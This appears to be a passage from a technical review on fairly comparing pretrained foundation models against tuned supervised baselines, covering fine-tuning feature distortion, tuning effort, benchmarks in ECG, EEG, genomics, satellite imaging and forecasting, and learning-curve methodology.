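Training a probe changes only h and gives h = 1, which is correct even for new cases where x₂ isn't 0. Fine-tuning can change a, c and h, but c never moves because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. Training moves a and h until a·h = 1, which fits every label perfectly. If h starts at 0, training ends with a = 1.27 and h = 0.79. For a new case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network then outputs c·h = 0.79 when the answer should be 1. This error is caused by *feature distortion*: fine-tuning has rescaled a but not c, so the feature no longer combines x₁ and x₂ in the right proportion.

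The result depends on the head's starting value and the feature's learning rate. Let r be the head's learning rate divided by the feature's. When the training steps are small, h² − r·a² stays constant during training, and together with a·h = 1 this determines the result.

| Method | Final a | Final h | Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
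| Fine-tuning, head starts at 3 | 0.351 | 2.850 | 2.850 |
| Head starts at 0, feature learns 10 times slower | 1.045 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Head starts at 0, feature learns 100 times slower | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All six fit the training data exactly, so the problem doesn't show up in the training error. Kumar and colleagues prove a general form of this for two-layer linear networks. They also show that stopping early doesn't fix the problem, because the fine-tuned network does worse than the probe on the unseen directions throughout training.

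With fewer labels, fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in more directions. In a linear model, 200 recordings of 60,000 numbers each cover at most 200 directions, and the features change only in those. So distortion ought to be worse in small datasets. But the paper's experiments show the damage on *shifted* test data, which come from a different source than the training set, and they don't vary the number of labels. Averaged over ten image benchmarks, fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on test images from the training source and probing reached 83%. On shifted images, fine-tuning fell to 59% and probing to 66%. For the clinic, a shift might be a new ECG machine or another hospital's patients.

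Kumar and colleagues proposed fitting a probe first and fine-tuning the whole network from there. The head then starts near its correct value, so fine-tuning should change the features less. This method was 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning on unshifted images and 10 points better on shifted ones. They also found that fine-tuning can beat probing on shifted data when the pretrained features are weaker or the shift is small.

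### Evidence since 2022

Later work also suggests that fine-tuning can do harm, though it's less clear that distortion is always the cause. Kokate and colleagues compared frozen probes with full fine-tuning in 109 combinations of EEG model, task and electrode conversion. Fine-tuning was worse by more than 1 point in 28 of them, and its effect depended heavily on the model. EEGPT, with 25 million parameters, did worse in 19 of 24 combinations, by 5.1 points on average. On one four-class task of imagined movement, it fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. CBraMod, with 5 million parameters, improved in 19 of 25 combinations and gained 5.9 points on average.

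They attribute these losses to feature distortion. But they measured accuracy, not the features, and used one fine-tuning learning rate for all five models. A learning rate too high for EEGPT would produce the same losses and be easier to fix.

If distortion is at work, extra labels can do harm because they add training in the directions that the labelled data cover. *RINO* (2026) used between 0.1% and 100% of a labelled dataset to fine-tune models that classify sprays of particles from collisions, then tested them on shifted data. One model, MPMv2, did best with 10% of the labels and worse with all of them. That is consistent with distortion, though it's a single curve. *FACT* (2026), which studies how to choose examples for experts to label, uses the same theory to argue against full fine-tuning when the labelled set is small.

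*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) examines the harder case in which pretraining has found most of the useful features but missed one. A probe on the frozen network can't learn the missing feature, so some of the network's internal weights have to change. In the paper's experiment, each example has 500 measurements, the network has already learned 20 features and must learn one more, and there are 4,000 labels. Learning all 21 features from scratch would mean estimating 10,500 weights, more than there are labels, while learning only the new feature means estimating 500.

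They measured distortion by refitting the output weights to the original pretraining task after fine-tuning and checking how much worse the network had become at it. Full fine-tuning distorted the old features from the start and generalised badly. Probing first did well initially but ended with about as much distortion. The probe makes up for the missing feature by giving the old ones the wrong output weights, and when fine-tuning corrects those weights, it changes the features too. So the perfect score for "probe first" in the table above depends on the pretrained feature being complete.

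When the inner layer was trained much more slowly than the output layer, the network learned the new feature with almost no distortion. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in the limit where the output layer learns infinitely faster, the number of labels required grows with the number of measurements and doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. Penalizing changes to the inner layer's pretrained weights also worked well. Both methods needed many more passes through the data, so a researcher who stops early might wrongly reject them. The proof assumes that pretraining recovered the old features exactly and that the features are unrelated to each other, although the experiments relax the second assumption.

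### Slower learning in the early layers

Practitioners used different learning rates for different layers well before this theory, and Howard and Ruder did so in 2018. Al-Masud and colleagues tested how much this matters for ECG models. They split each pretrained network into two parts and trained one at a hundredth of the head's learning rate and the other at a tenth, with the early layers typically getting the lower rate. They fine-tuned all eight models with and without these reductions on three datasets. The table gives the AUROCs for PTB-XL.

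| Model | Reduced learning rates | Same rate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-CPC | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.940 | 0.779 |
| ECGFounder | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| ECG-FM | 0.927 | 0.504 |
| MERL | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.915 | 0.499 |
| ST-MEM | 0.908 | 0.891 |
| ECGFM-KED | 0.889 | 0.918 |

With the learning-rate reductions, six of the eight models improved on PTB-XL, ECGFounder hardly changed, and ECGFM-KED got worse. Without them, ECG-FM and HuBERT-ECG failed to train and did no better than guessing on all three datasets. Someone who fine-tuned ECG-FM with a single learning rate of 0.001, the rate used here for the head, could have concluded that its pretraining was worthless.

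The reductions also lower the average learning rate of the whole network, and a uniformly smaller rate might have fixed the two failed models as well. The benchmark didn't test this, so it doesn't show that the improvement came from using different rates for different layers.

### The choice of method can change the ranking

In the same benchmark, a model's rank can depend heavily on the adaptation method. ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA rank about the same on adult ECG interpretation whether fine-tuned or frozen. But in predicting non-cardiac discharge diagnoses, ECG-FM tied for first of ten models after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.719, and came last when frozen, with 0.616 under the attention head and 0.599 under the linear probe. Its pretrained features are evidently a good starting point for fine-tuning but not much use without it.

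The choice of adaptation method can also determine whether pretraining beats the supervised baseline. On PTB, the baseline, S4, scored 0.654, while ECG-CPC scored 0.702 with fine-tuning, 0.716 with the attention head and 0.578 with a linear probe. Testing only linear probes would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing either of the other methods. In the benchmark's rankings, which treat statistically indistinguishable models as tied, S4 came eighth on PTB against fine-tuned models and tied for first against linear probes. PTB is small and the scores are noisy, but the gaps are large enough to take seriously.

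Using the same adaptation method at every dataset size can also distort the measured effect of adding labels. Chen and colleagues found that the pretraining gain in EEG models grew from 0.4 to 8.2 percentage points as the share of training data used rose from 2% to 100%, the reverse of what the simple theory predicts. But that experiment used only full fine-tuning. If a probe would have done better at 2%, part of the growth comes from using a method suited to large datasets on a small one.

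A fair test should therefore try several adaptation methods at every training-set size and choose between them by validation score, since the best method with 100 labels may not be the best with 10,000. Reasonable candidates are a linear probe with a tuned penalty, an attention probe, LoRA, and full fine-tuning with lower learning rates in the early layers. With as few labels as the clinic has, the list should be short. The clinic's 50 validation recordings would include about 5 with atrial fibrillation, so if it tried 40 configurations, the best score might be due to chance.

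## Choosing and tuning the supervised baseline

A foundation model may score badly only because it needs a different adaptation method or a lower learning rate, and poor tuning can hold back the small model too. A network trained from random weights has many *hyperparameters*, settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the length of the filters. Poor choices can leave the network far below its best score, and the shortfall then looks like a benefit of pretraining. In several published comparisons, changing the baseline affected the result more than changing the foundation model did.

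The fullest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who asked how well supervised models do in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting when researchers put real effort into them. Experts normally develop such models by hand, but that was impractical for more than fifty tasks, so they automated the work with DASHA for classification and Auto-AR for forecasting. Both use only data from the target task.

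### Searching for the right filters

DASHA starts from a convolutional network. Each layer slides short lists of weights, called filters, along the input. At each position, a filter multiplies some of the input values by its weights and adds up the products. The *kernel size* is the number of values it multiplies, and the *dilation rate* is the spacing between them. With kernel size k and dilation rate r, a filter spans (k − 1)·r + 1 values.

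The clinic's ECGs have 500 measurements per second, so a filter with kernel size 3 and dilation rate 1 covers 3 measurements, or 6 milliseconds, and can detect a sharp edge. A filter with kernel size 11 and dilation rate 15 has only eight more weights but covers 151 measurements, about 0.3 seconds, so it can detect the shape of a large part of a heartbeat. The short filters in standard networks mostly come from work on photographs, where they suit the data.

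The procedure takes a standard design, either a wide ResNet or a U-Net, and runs a search method called DASH to pick a kernel size and dilation rate for every layer. The search takes less time than training the network once. Another method, ASHA, then tries 200 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and other training settings. It drops the worse half after each short round, so only the most promising combinations train for the full 20 passes through the data. The procedure then trains the best combination for 200 passes and uses validation scores to choose between the two designs. Xu and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what supervised learning can achieve, since a human expert might find something better.

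### Genomics

The genomics test was the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark, a set of 18 tasks in which a model classifies stretches of DNA 200 to 600 bases long. Ten tasks concern histone marks, chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around. The other eight concern regulatory regions and splice sites, the points where a cell cuts RNA. Each task has between 5,509 and 53,276 training sequences, so labels are not especially scarce.

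DASHA scored 0.761 on average, and the best foundation model, Caduceus-PH, scored 0.725. The average combines accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation, all of which equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Parameters | All 18 tasks | 10 histone tasks | Other 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA, no pretraining | up to 10.5 million | 0.761 | 0.694 | 0.846 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 0.725 | 0.635 | 0.838 |
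| HyenaDNA-1K | 1.6 million | 0.708 | 0.610 | 0.831 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | 0.700 | 0.573 | 0.858 |
| Plain wide ResNet, no pretraining | 2.0 million | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.733 |

DASHA's lead comes almost entirely from the histone tasks, where even the plain wide ResNet beat every foundation model. NT-Multispecies was slightly ahead of DASHA on the other eight tasks. DASHA barely beat NT-Multispecies by average rank over all 18 tasks (3.69 versus 3.81).

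The plain networks also show that relying on a single baseline is risky. On three-class splice site classification, the wide ResNet reached an accuracy of 0.457, against 0.955 for the U-Net, 0.979 for DASHA and 0.847 to 0.984 for the foundation models. If it had been the only baseline, every foundation model would have seemed far ahead. On most histone tasks, though, the same network would have made pretraining look useless.

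However, Xu and colleagues did not treat the two sides equally. They copied the foundation models' scores from earlier publications and assumed the developers had tuned those models as well as they could.

### Satellite images

For satellite imaging, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation models themselves on nine classification tasks, such as recognising crops or brick kilns. DOFA-Large, with 337 million parameters, averaged 78.80, while DASHA averaged 77.85 with at most 32.4 million parameters. DOFA-Base and CROMA-Large also scored slightly higher than DASHA, and the other foundation models scored lower.

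All the foundation models beat the plain convolutional networks. The plain wide ResNet scored 73.97, and the best plain network, a U-Net, scored 75.73. Searching for filters and training settings raised the wide ResNet's score by 3.9 points, more than the 2.1-point gap between the best and worst pretrained models. A paper that used only a plain ResNet as its baseline could correctly report a large win for pretraining and still mislead readers who have time to tune a supervised model.

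Some details of this test favoured DASHA and others favoured the foundation models. Xu and colleagues tried only four learning rates for each foundation model, compared with 200 combinations for DASHA. Even after tuning, the foundation models scored lower on older benchmarks than their developers had reported, so a more skilled user might get better results from them. But Xu and colleagues followed earlier papers in tuning the foundation models without a separate validation set, while DASHA held data back for validation. They describe this arrangement as less favourable to DASHA.

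### Forecasting with 513 numbers

DASHA did not do well at forecasting, so there the researchers turned to *autoregression* (AR), a method about a century old. It predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the most recent ones:

next value = α₀ + α₁·(latest value) + α₂·(the one before) + … + α_L·(the value L steps back)

The number of past values, L, is the *lookback*. Xu and colleagues allowed lookbacks of up to 512, which gives at most 513 weights to estimate.

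Auto-AR first applies a statistical test to decide whether to model the values or the changes from one value to the next. It then chooses the lookback with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra weight. Finally, it fits one set of weights to all the channels of the dataset, treating each channel as a separate series.

Most software packages limit Auto-ARIMA, the usual automated baseline, to a lookback of about five values. On hourly electricity data, that is too short to include the same time yesterday, whereas 512 values cover three weeks. Researchers took Auto-ARIMA to be stronger than autoregression alone because it also uses past forecast errors, but it is too slow with longer lookbacks. Auto-AR therefore keeps only the autoregression and runs on a graphics processor.

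The test covered seven datasets at four forecasting distances each, or 28 tasks. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Average RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| TTM (A), pretrained | 5 million | 0.538 |
| S²IP-LLM, pretrained | 345 million | 0.545 |
| MOMENT, pretrained | 385 million | 0.550 |
| Auto-AR | at most 513 | 0.551 |
| Untuned AR with a long lookback | 513 | 0.556 |
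| DLinear, a linear network | 700,000 | 0.567 |
| TimesFM, pretrained, no training on the task | 200 million | 0.574 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 10 | 0.896 |

Replacing Auto-ARIMA with Auto-AR cut the error by 38%. Replacing Auto-AR with the best foundation model cut it by a further 2%. The paper's introduction slightly overstates the result by saying that tuned autoregression matches or beats every open-source foundation model, because TTM was ahead on three of the four summary measures. But an autoregression with 513 weights did about as well as MOMENT, which has 385 million.

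The main comparison leaves out Toto, a foundation model that was not openly available at the time. On the six datasets with results for both, Toto had an RMSE of 0.505 and Auto-AR 0.534. Toto's forecasts were *zero-shot*, meaning that it received the recent history of each series as input but its weights were not updated on the target data. Xu and colleagues attribute most of Toto's lead to one dataset, on which its squared error was as little as a third of Auto-AR's. They also fitted an autoregression to only the 512 past values that a zero-shot model receives. For short forecasts, it was competitive with every foundation model except Toto.

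### The test with a fifth of the data

Xu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 20% of the training data, using the best foundation models from each field. Two foundation models then beat the supervised baseline in genomics, and one did in each of the other two fields. The reversal was clearest in genomics, where no foundation model had a higher average than DASHA on the full data. The ranking of the foundation models also changed. The worst of the three genomics models in this test on the full data was the best on 20% of it.

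This is only weak evidence that pretraining matters more when there are fewer labels. A fifth of the genomics tasks' training data is still between about 1,100 and 10,700 sequences, far more than the clinic has. The test shows that a well-developed baseline can remain competitive with a few thousand labels, but it didn't cover training sets of a few hundred.

### Have newer models passed these baselines?

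In genomics, *SPACE* (2025) tests a DNA model on a revised set of 18 Nucleotide Transformer tasks, all of which use human DNA. The histone tasks that gave DASHA its lead use yeast DNA, so scores on the revised set can't be compared with the earlier score of 0.761.

The baselines in some other genomics papers leave the question open. *JanusDNA* (2025) includes a supervised convolutional network of 264,000 parameters on the eight Genomic Benchmarks tasks. The new model had the best result on three tasks, but the paper describes the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that good models all score about the same. On the Nucleotide Transformer tasks, the paper compares JanusDNA with five other models, all pretrained.

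*Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) gives stronger evidence for pretraining. It tested two supervised networks designed for DNA, Basenji and LegNet, which did well on some tasks but less consistently than foundation models across the benchmark. The paper suggests that pretraining may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that both networks were built for particular tasks, and a design with fixed filters won't suit all 18 tasks in the benchmark. DASHA had the advantage of choosing new filters for each task, so the fixed networks are a weaker test of supervised training than DASHA.

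*Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on satellite images. It compares 13 foundation models with a U-Net of 14.8 million parameters trained from scratch. The six tasks involve outlining ice features, such as glacial lakes and the fronts where glaciers break off into the sea. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area marked by both the model and the correct map divided by the area marked by either, calculated for each class and then averaged.

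| How the foundation models were trained | U-Net | Best foundation model | Foundation models ahead of the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, trained output layers | 69.31 | 67.86 (TerraMind) | 0 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned, one learning rate for all | 69.31 | 67.97 (GFM-Swin) | 0 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate chosen for each model and task | 69.31 | 70.89 (TerraMind) | 4 of 13 |
| Frozen network, 10% of the labels | 59.65 | 63.35 (DOFA) | 5 of 13 |

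When every model used a learning rate of 0.0001, the U-Net came first, as readers of Xu and colleagues might expect. That rate was too high for most of the pretrained models, so poor tuning put them, rather than the supervised baseline, at a disadvantage. RemoteCLIP, for example, scored 33.55 points higher on glacier fronts with a rate ten times lower.

The U-Net's 69.31 in the third row is its score at the fixed learning rate. If its rate is also chosen by validation score, its average drops to 67.68 and seven foundation models beat it. Most of that drop comes from sea ice, a task with only 51 validation scenes, where choosing by validation score lowered the average foundation model's result too. Leaving sea ice out is probably fairer. On the other five tasks, TerraMind averages 80.6 and the U-Net 77.7 at the fixed rate, so TerraMind's lead doesn't depend on how the noisy sea ice task is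 treated.

But Kaushik and colleagues tuned only the U-Net's learning rate, not its filters. In the earlier satellite test, DASHA scored 2.1 points above a plain U-Net, and a similar gain here would remove much of TerraMind's lead. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so this is only a rough guide. The U-Net also had the advantage of seeing every available band and the whole image tile, while several foundation models received fewer bands and all of them worked on smaller crops.

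A "supervised" baseline may itself be pretrained. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025), another satellite study, compares five foundation models with two U-Nets for mapping Alpine habitats. Both U-Nets start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They count as supervised in the paper because their pretraining used labels and everyday photographs rather than unlabelled satellite images. Comparing against them is reasonable when choosing a model, but it can't show what satellite pretraining adds over training from scratch.

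Foundation models have advanced most clearly in forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) examined a snapshot of results from GIFT-Eval, a large public forecasting benchmark, in which all three zero-shot foundation models had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline listed. *$t_0$* (2026), a report on a new forecasting model, also states that the best zero-shot models now beat baselines tuned for each task. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) found that most zero-shot models beat two baselines at predicting activity in business and hospital processes, with the newest models furthest ahead. Fine-tuning gave inconsistent gains.

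These wins are over the usual baselines, which are not necessarily the best ones. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) uses Auto-ARIMA, AutoETS (a method that gives older observations less weight) and a combination of the two as its classical forecasting baselines. In the earlier test, Auto-ARIMA finished far behind when it had the usual short lookback. The study of business processes used two baselines, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the last season's values. The naive forecast had a lower average error than XGBoost on three of the four datasets, so XGBoost was a weak baseline there.

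*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses as baselines an ARIMA model with fixed settings and a PatchTST neural network reduced to one layer, one attention head and 32-dimensional representations. These settings were meant to match the foundation models' speed, which is reasonable if speed matters most, but the comparison doesn't show how accurate a supervised model can be.

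Simple methods also still beat foundation models on some simple or unusual series. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on made-up series for which a classical model should be nearly perfect. The three models forecast plain exponential growth poorly and made little use of a second series that signals changes in the first in advance. *Context parroting* (2025) studied chaotic systems, which follow exact rules but are hard to predict far ahead. A method that copies from the series' own history was more accurate than six foundation models and needed less compute.

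These results suggest that a current forecasting model is a good default for someone with many ordinary series and no time to tune. They don't yet show that it beats a long-lookback autoregression fitted to plenty of data. A GIFT-Eval score for Auto-AR would do much to settle that.

### EEGNet before and after tuning

Tuning had an especially large effect in *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026), which tested five supervised networks and four foundation models on brain-wave recordings, first with default settings and then after tuning. One of the datasets, BCI Competition IV-2b, comes from nine people who imagined moving their left or right hand. The researchers trained the models on data from eight people, tested them on the ninth, and repeated this until everyone had been the test person once.

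The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the accuracy within each class averaged over the classes, so guessing between two hands gives 0.5.

| Model | Parameters | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1,600 to 9,400 | 0.498 | 0.680 |
| MSCFormer | 26,000 to 1.1 million | 0.658 | 0.639 |
| Neuro-GPT, pretrained | 79.8 million | 0.645 | 0.602 |
| NeuroLM, pretrained | 253 million | 0.586 | 0.610 |
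| EEGPT, pretrained | 101 million | 0.577 | 0.572 |
| LaBraM, pretrained | 5.8 million | 0.532 | 0.544 |

EEGNet did no better than guessing with its default settings, but after tuning it beat all four foundation models, including one with at least 25,000 times as many parameters. A paper whose only baseline was the default EEGNet would have reported that all four beat it.

The size of EEGNet's gain reflects the weak default as much as the tuning. EEGNet was designed for EEG, so when it scored at chance with default settings, it had probably failed to train. The tuned network's filters ranged from 51 to 151 measurements long and its learning rate varied more than tenfold, depending on which person was left out. MSCFormer also beat every foundation model in the table, scoring 0.658 with default settings, so the small models' win on this dataset doesn't depend on EEGNet alone.

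Tuning sometimes lowered scores. Neuro-GPT lost 0.043 and MSCFormer 0.019, since the settings that do best on validation data may not do best on a new person. Scores varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.049 for the tuned EEGNet and 0.069 for the default Neuro-GPT. The 0.035 gap between these two models is therefore much less certain than EEGNet's gain of 0.182.

The foundation models did better on the two large clinical datasets. On TUEV, which has 112,491 short recordings of six kinds of event, the tuned EEGPT reached 0.562. Tuning raised the best supervised network, TS-SEFFNet, from 0.418 to 0.486, which closed only part of the gap. On TUAB, which has 409,445 recordings to classify as normal or abnormal, LaBraM reached 0.808, only slightly above the 0.800 that TS-SEFFNet reached with its default settings.

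On a fourth dataset, SEED-IV, which concerns emotions, tuning instead shifted the lead from a supervised network to a foundation model. With default settings, the best foundation model scored 0.308 and a supervised network 0.363. After tuning, the foundation model EEGPT scored 0.389 and the best supervised network 0.369, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The foundation models won where labels were plentiful and lost on the small dataset, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. A likely reason is that the clinical recordings resemble the data used for pretraining, while the imagined-movement recordings have only three channels and a different purpose. Pretraining did help the foundation models on the small dataset, according to separate tests in which Wang and colleagues removed it, but not enough to match a tuned network with a few thousand parameters.

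### What equal tuning means

Wang and colleagues tuned the supervised networks with ASHA, the same early-stopping search as in DASHA, over a wide range of settings that included the networks' design, but they tried only a small fixed grid for the foundation models.

One defence of tuning the two models differently is that a pretrained network has a fixed design, so there is less to choose, while networks trained from scratch are usually more sensitive to their settings. Running hundreds of trials on a network with 253 million parameters would also take far too much computing.

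The objection is that a model with fixed weights can still be hard to adapt. The grid for a foundation model could include the learning rate for each group of layers, the adaptation method, the rank of LoRA and the number of training passes. Two of the ECG models in Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark did poorly until the pretrained layers were given lower learning rates. In this study, the small grid raised EEGPT's score on SEED-IV by 0.081, and a larger grid might have raised it further. The finding that default baselines are unreliable can be trusted, but the exact ranking on the small dataset is less certain.

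Giving both sides an equal number of trials can handicap the small network. The search for EEGNet covered two numbers of filters, two depth settings and five lengths for each of two kinds of filter, which makes 100 designs. Options for batch size, training length and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) raised the total to 1,800 combinations, before choosing a learning rate and a weight decay. Twenty trials would barely sample that space, but on a pretrained network they could cover four learning rates for each of five adaptation methods.

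Equal computing time corrects for the difference in size, but it can give the small model thousands of trials, and with few validation labels the best trial may have won only by chance. Equal computing time doesn't always favour the small model. The table gives the hours of computing time on one graphics processor that Xu and colleagues report for their baselines and for some of the foundation models. The tuning times for the genomics foundation models are partly estimates.

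| Field | Model | Tuning | One final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | DASHA | 1.82 | 0.36 |
| Genomics | Caduceus-PH | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Genomics | NT-Multispecies (500 million) | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Satellite images | DASHA | 29.24 | 8.97 |
| Satellite images | DOFA-Large | 75.04 | 18.76 |
| Forecasting | Auto-AR | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forecasting | TTM (A) | not known | 0.71 |

DASHA would have had to cut its genomics search by about four-fifths to stay within Caduceus-PH's computing time. In forecasting, the whole Auto-AR procedure took less time than fine-tuning TTM once. These figures omit the computing time used for pretraining, which is reasonable for the clinic, since it can download the weights free, but not for anyone deciding whether to build a new foundation model.

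Researchers should probably tune each model with a search that suits it and continue until more trials stop helping. They can check this by recording the best validation score so far after every trial. If either model's curve is still rising when the search ends, that model needs more tuning. Papers should report the ranges searched, the number of trials, the computing time and the scores with default settings, so that readers can see how much of a result comes from tuning. As with adaptation methods, researchers should repeat the search at each training-set size.

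### Three baselines to include

A comparison should include at least one linear or classical method. In forecasting, it should include both an autoregression with a long lookback, which beat DASHA, and a seasonal naive forecast, which mostly beat XGBoost. For the clinic, the method could be a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) on a few hand-made measurements, such as how much the time between heartbeats varies. It has so few weights that 200 recordings may be enough to fit it, and it could be hard to beat because an irregular rhythm is the main sign of atrial fibrillation.

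The comparison should also include a compact network designed for the field, such as EEGNet for brain waves, a U-Net for outlining objects in images or S4 for ECGs. Their published default settings can work poorly, as the chance-level result for EEGNet shows, so the search should cover filter lengths as well as the learning rate.

The last baseline is a general network with a proper search, such as a wide ResNet whose filters DASHA has chosen. It is included in case the specialists' design is poor or was made for a slightly different task, as may have happened with Basenji and LegNet. The clinic has few validation recordings, so it would use a one-dimensional version with few filters and a short list of settings. If the general network beats the specialised one by a wide margin, the clinic should suspect that the specialised network hasn't trained properly and check its settings before comparing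 either with a foundation model.

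## Varying the training-set size and comparing learning curves

If the clinic compares ECGFounder with S4 on its 200 training recordings, it learns which model is better with 200 labels, but the answer could be different with 800. A learning curve plots error against the number of labels, so it covers a range of training-set sizes. Researchers draw one by training each model on increasingly large subsets of the same dataset. How they choose the subsets can change the shape of the curve.

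### Choosing the subsets

Researchers should first set aside one test set and use it at every training-set size, because otherwise a change in score between 100 and 200 recordings might only reflect different test cases. The training subsets should double in size, for instance 25, 50, 100 and 200 recordings. Doubling puts more points at the low end, where the error usually changes fastest. If computing time grows in proportion to the data, training on all the smaller subsets together also takes less time than training on the largest one.

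The subsets should be nested, so that the 50 recordings include the first 25, just as a clinic that labels more data keeps what it has. But if the first 25 recordings are unusual, every larger subset will include them. Repeating the whole sequence with several different shuffles averages out some of this chance variation. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, used separate parts of the data instead. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, they trained one model on 400 images per class, two on 200, four on 100, eight on 50 and sixteen on 25. The smallest training sets, whose results vary most by chance, got the most repeats.

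Researchers should create smaller training sets by sampling patients rather than individual recordings. Suppose a dataset has 100 patients with three recordings each. A random third of the recordings will include about 70 of the patients, but a hospital with a third as much data would have only about 33. The random subset therefore makes 100 labels look more useful than they would be to that hospital. Researchers can instead shuffle the patients and add them one at a time, including all of each patient's recordings. If the model is meant for use in new hospitals, they should shuffle hospitals instead.

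Small subsets also need a controlled mix of classes. If 20 of the clinic's 200 training recordings show atrial fibrillation, a random draw of 25 will include none of those 20 about 6% of the time. *Stratified* sampling prevents this by keeping each class's share the same at every size. Some studies use equal numbers of each class instead, which makes the learning problem easier but understates the labelling effort. At the clinic's rate of one positive in ten, a cardiologist would have to read about 320 recordings to find 32 positives.

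The validation set should shrink along with the training set. In *Phenomenon-Graph JEPA*, Álvarez Casado, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise four breathing patterns from radar and camera signals. Their smallest training set had four labelled episodes of about 30 seconds each, but they decided when to stop training using a validation set of 120 more labelled episodes from ten people. They state that their label counts exclude the validation set, but a user with only four labelled episodes still couldn't reproduce the result.

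If the clinic keeps its ratio of four training recordings to one validation recording, a training set of 25 comes with about 6 validation recordings, perhaps one of them with atrial fibrillation, which is too few for choosing settings. Cross-validation makes better use of the 31 recordings. The clinic divides them into five parts, trains on four and validates on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the validation set once, and picks the settings with the best average score.

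### Tuning again at each size

The best settings for a large training set may be poor for a small one. In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) warn that tuning once and reusing the settings gives a worse curve than the model could achieve. In the worked example with 100 measurements, training from scratch is a better choice than a probe with b = 0.05 at 10,000 labels, but at 200 labels it has more than nine times the probe's excess error.

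Networks trained from scratch are usually more sensitive to their settings than pretrained models are, so reusing settings tuned on the full dataset tends to exaggerate the benefit of pretraining at small training-set sizes.

If the number of passes through the data is fixed, smaller training sets get fewer weight updates. With 100 passes and 64 recordings per update, a training set of 32,768 recordings gets 51,200 updates, and one of 256 gets only 400. A network that starts from random weights may need far more than 400. Researchers can keep the number of updates the same at every training-set size or, better, use the validation score to decide when to stop.

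### Fitting a formula to the points

A fitted formula makes it possible to compare curves between the measured sizes. The usual choice is a power law with a floor:

error(N) = C·N^(−α) + L0

N is the number of labelled training examples. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly the error falls, and L0 is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. If α is 0.3, each doubling of N removes about 19% of the error above L0. In the worked example with 100 measurements, L0 includes the noise that no model can predict and, for the probe, the signal that the pretrained features do not capture.

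The formula has three unknowns, so checking the fit requires at least four training-set sizes. Hoiem and colleagues suggest the full training set, half, a quarter and an eighth as a minimum. They also give more weight to the sizes with less random variation, normally the larger ones. Another useful check is to leave out the largest size, fit the rest and see how well the formula predicts the missing point.

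The power law is only one candidate formula for learning curves. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential formula fitted best on 64 and the power law on 13. For deep networks, they consider the power law only a good candidate, because few studies had tested it against alternatives.

The formula also fails for very small training sets. With C = 1, α = 0.3 and L0 = 0.10, it gives an error of 0.60 for 10 labels, which is worse than random guessing between two classes. Hoiem and colleagues similarly found that their results below 25 images per class did not fit the formula, because a classifier's error can't go much above that of guessing.

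Some curves don't have this shape. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for standard classifiers on 265 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves either got worse with more data at some point or improved too unevenly for the usual formulas to fit. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees but 28% for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. In the worked example, the error of least squares also peaks at about 100 labels. Researchers should therefore plot the measured points alongside the fit.

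### The label-efficiency ratio and the crossover point

The *label-efficiency ratio* is the number of labels the pretrained model needs, divided by the number the baseline needs, for the same score. A ratio below 1 favours pretraining. Suppose the fitted curves are:

Baseline error = N^(−0.3) + 0.10

Pretrained error = 0.6·N^(−0.3) + 0.12

The pretrained model starts with a lower error, but its error levels off at a higher value (0.12 versus 0.10 for the baseline). With 1,000 labels, the baseline's error is 0.1259 + 0.10 = 0.2259. The pretrained model reaches the same error when 0.6·N^(−0.3) = 0.2259 − 0.12 = 0.1059, so N^(−0.3) = 0.1765 and N = 0.1765^(−1/0.3) ≈ 324. The pretrained model therefore needs 324/1,000, or about 0.32, times as many labels as the baseline to reach this error.

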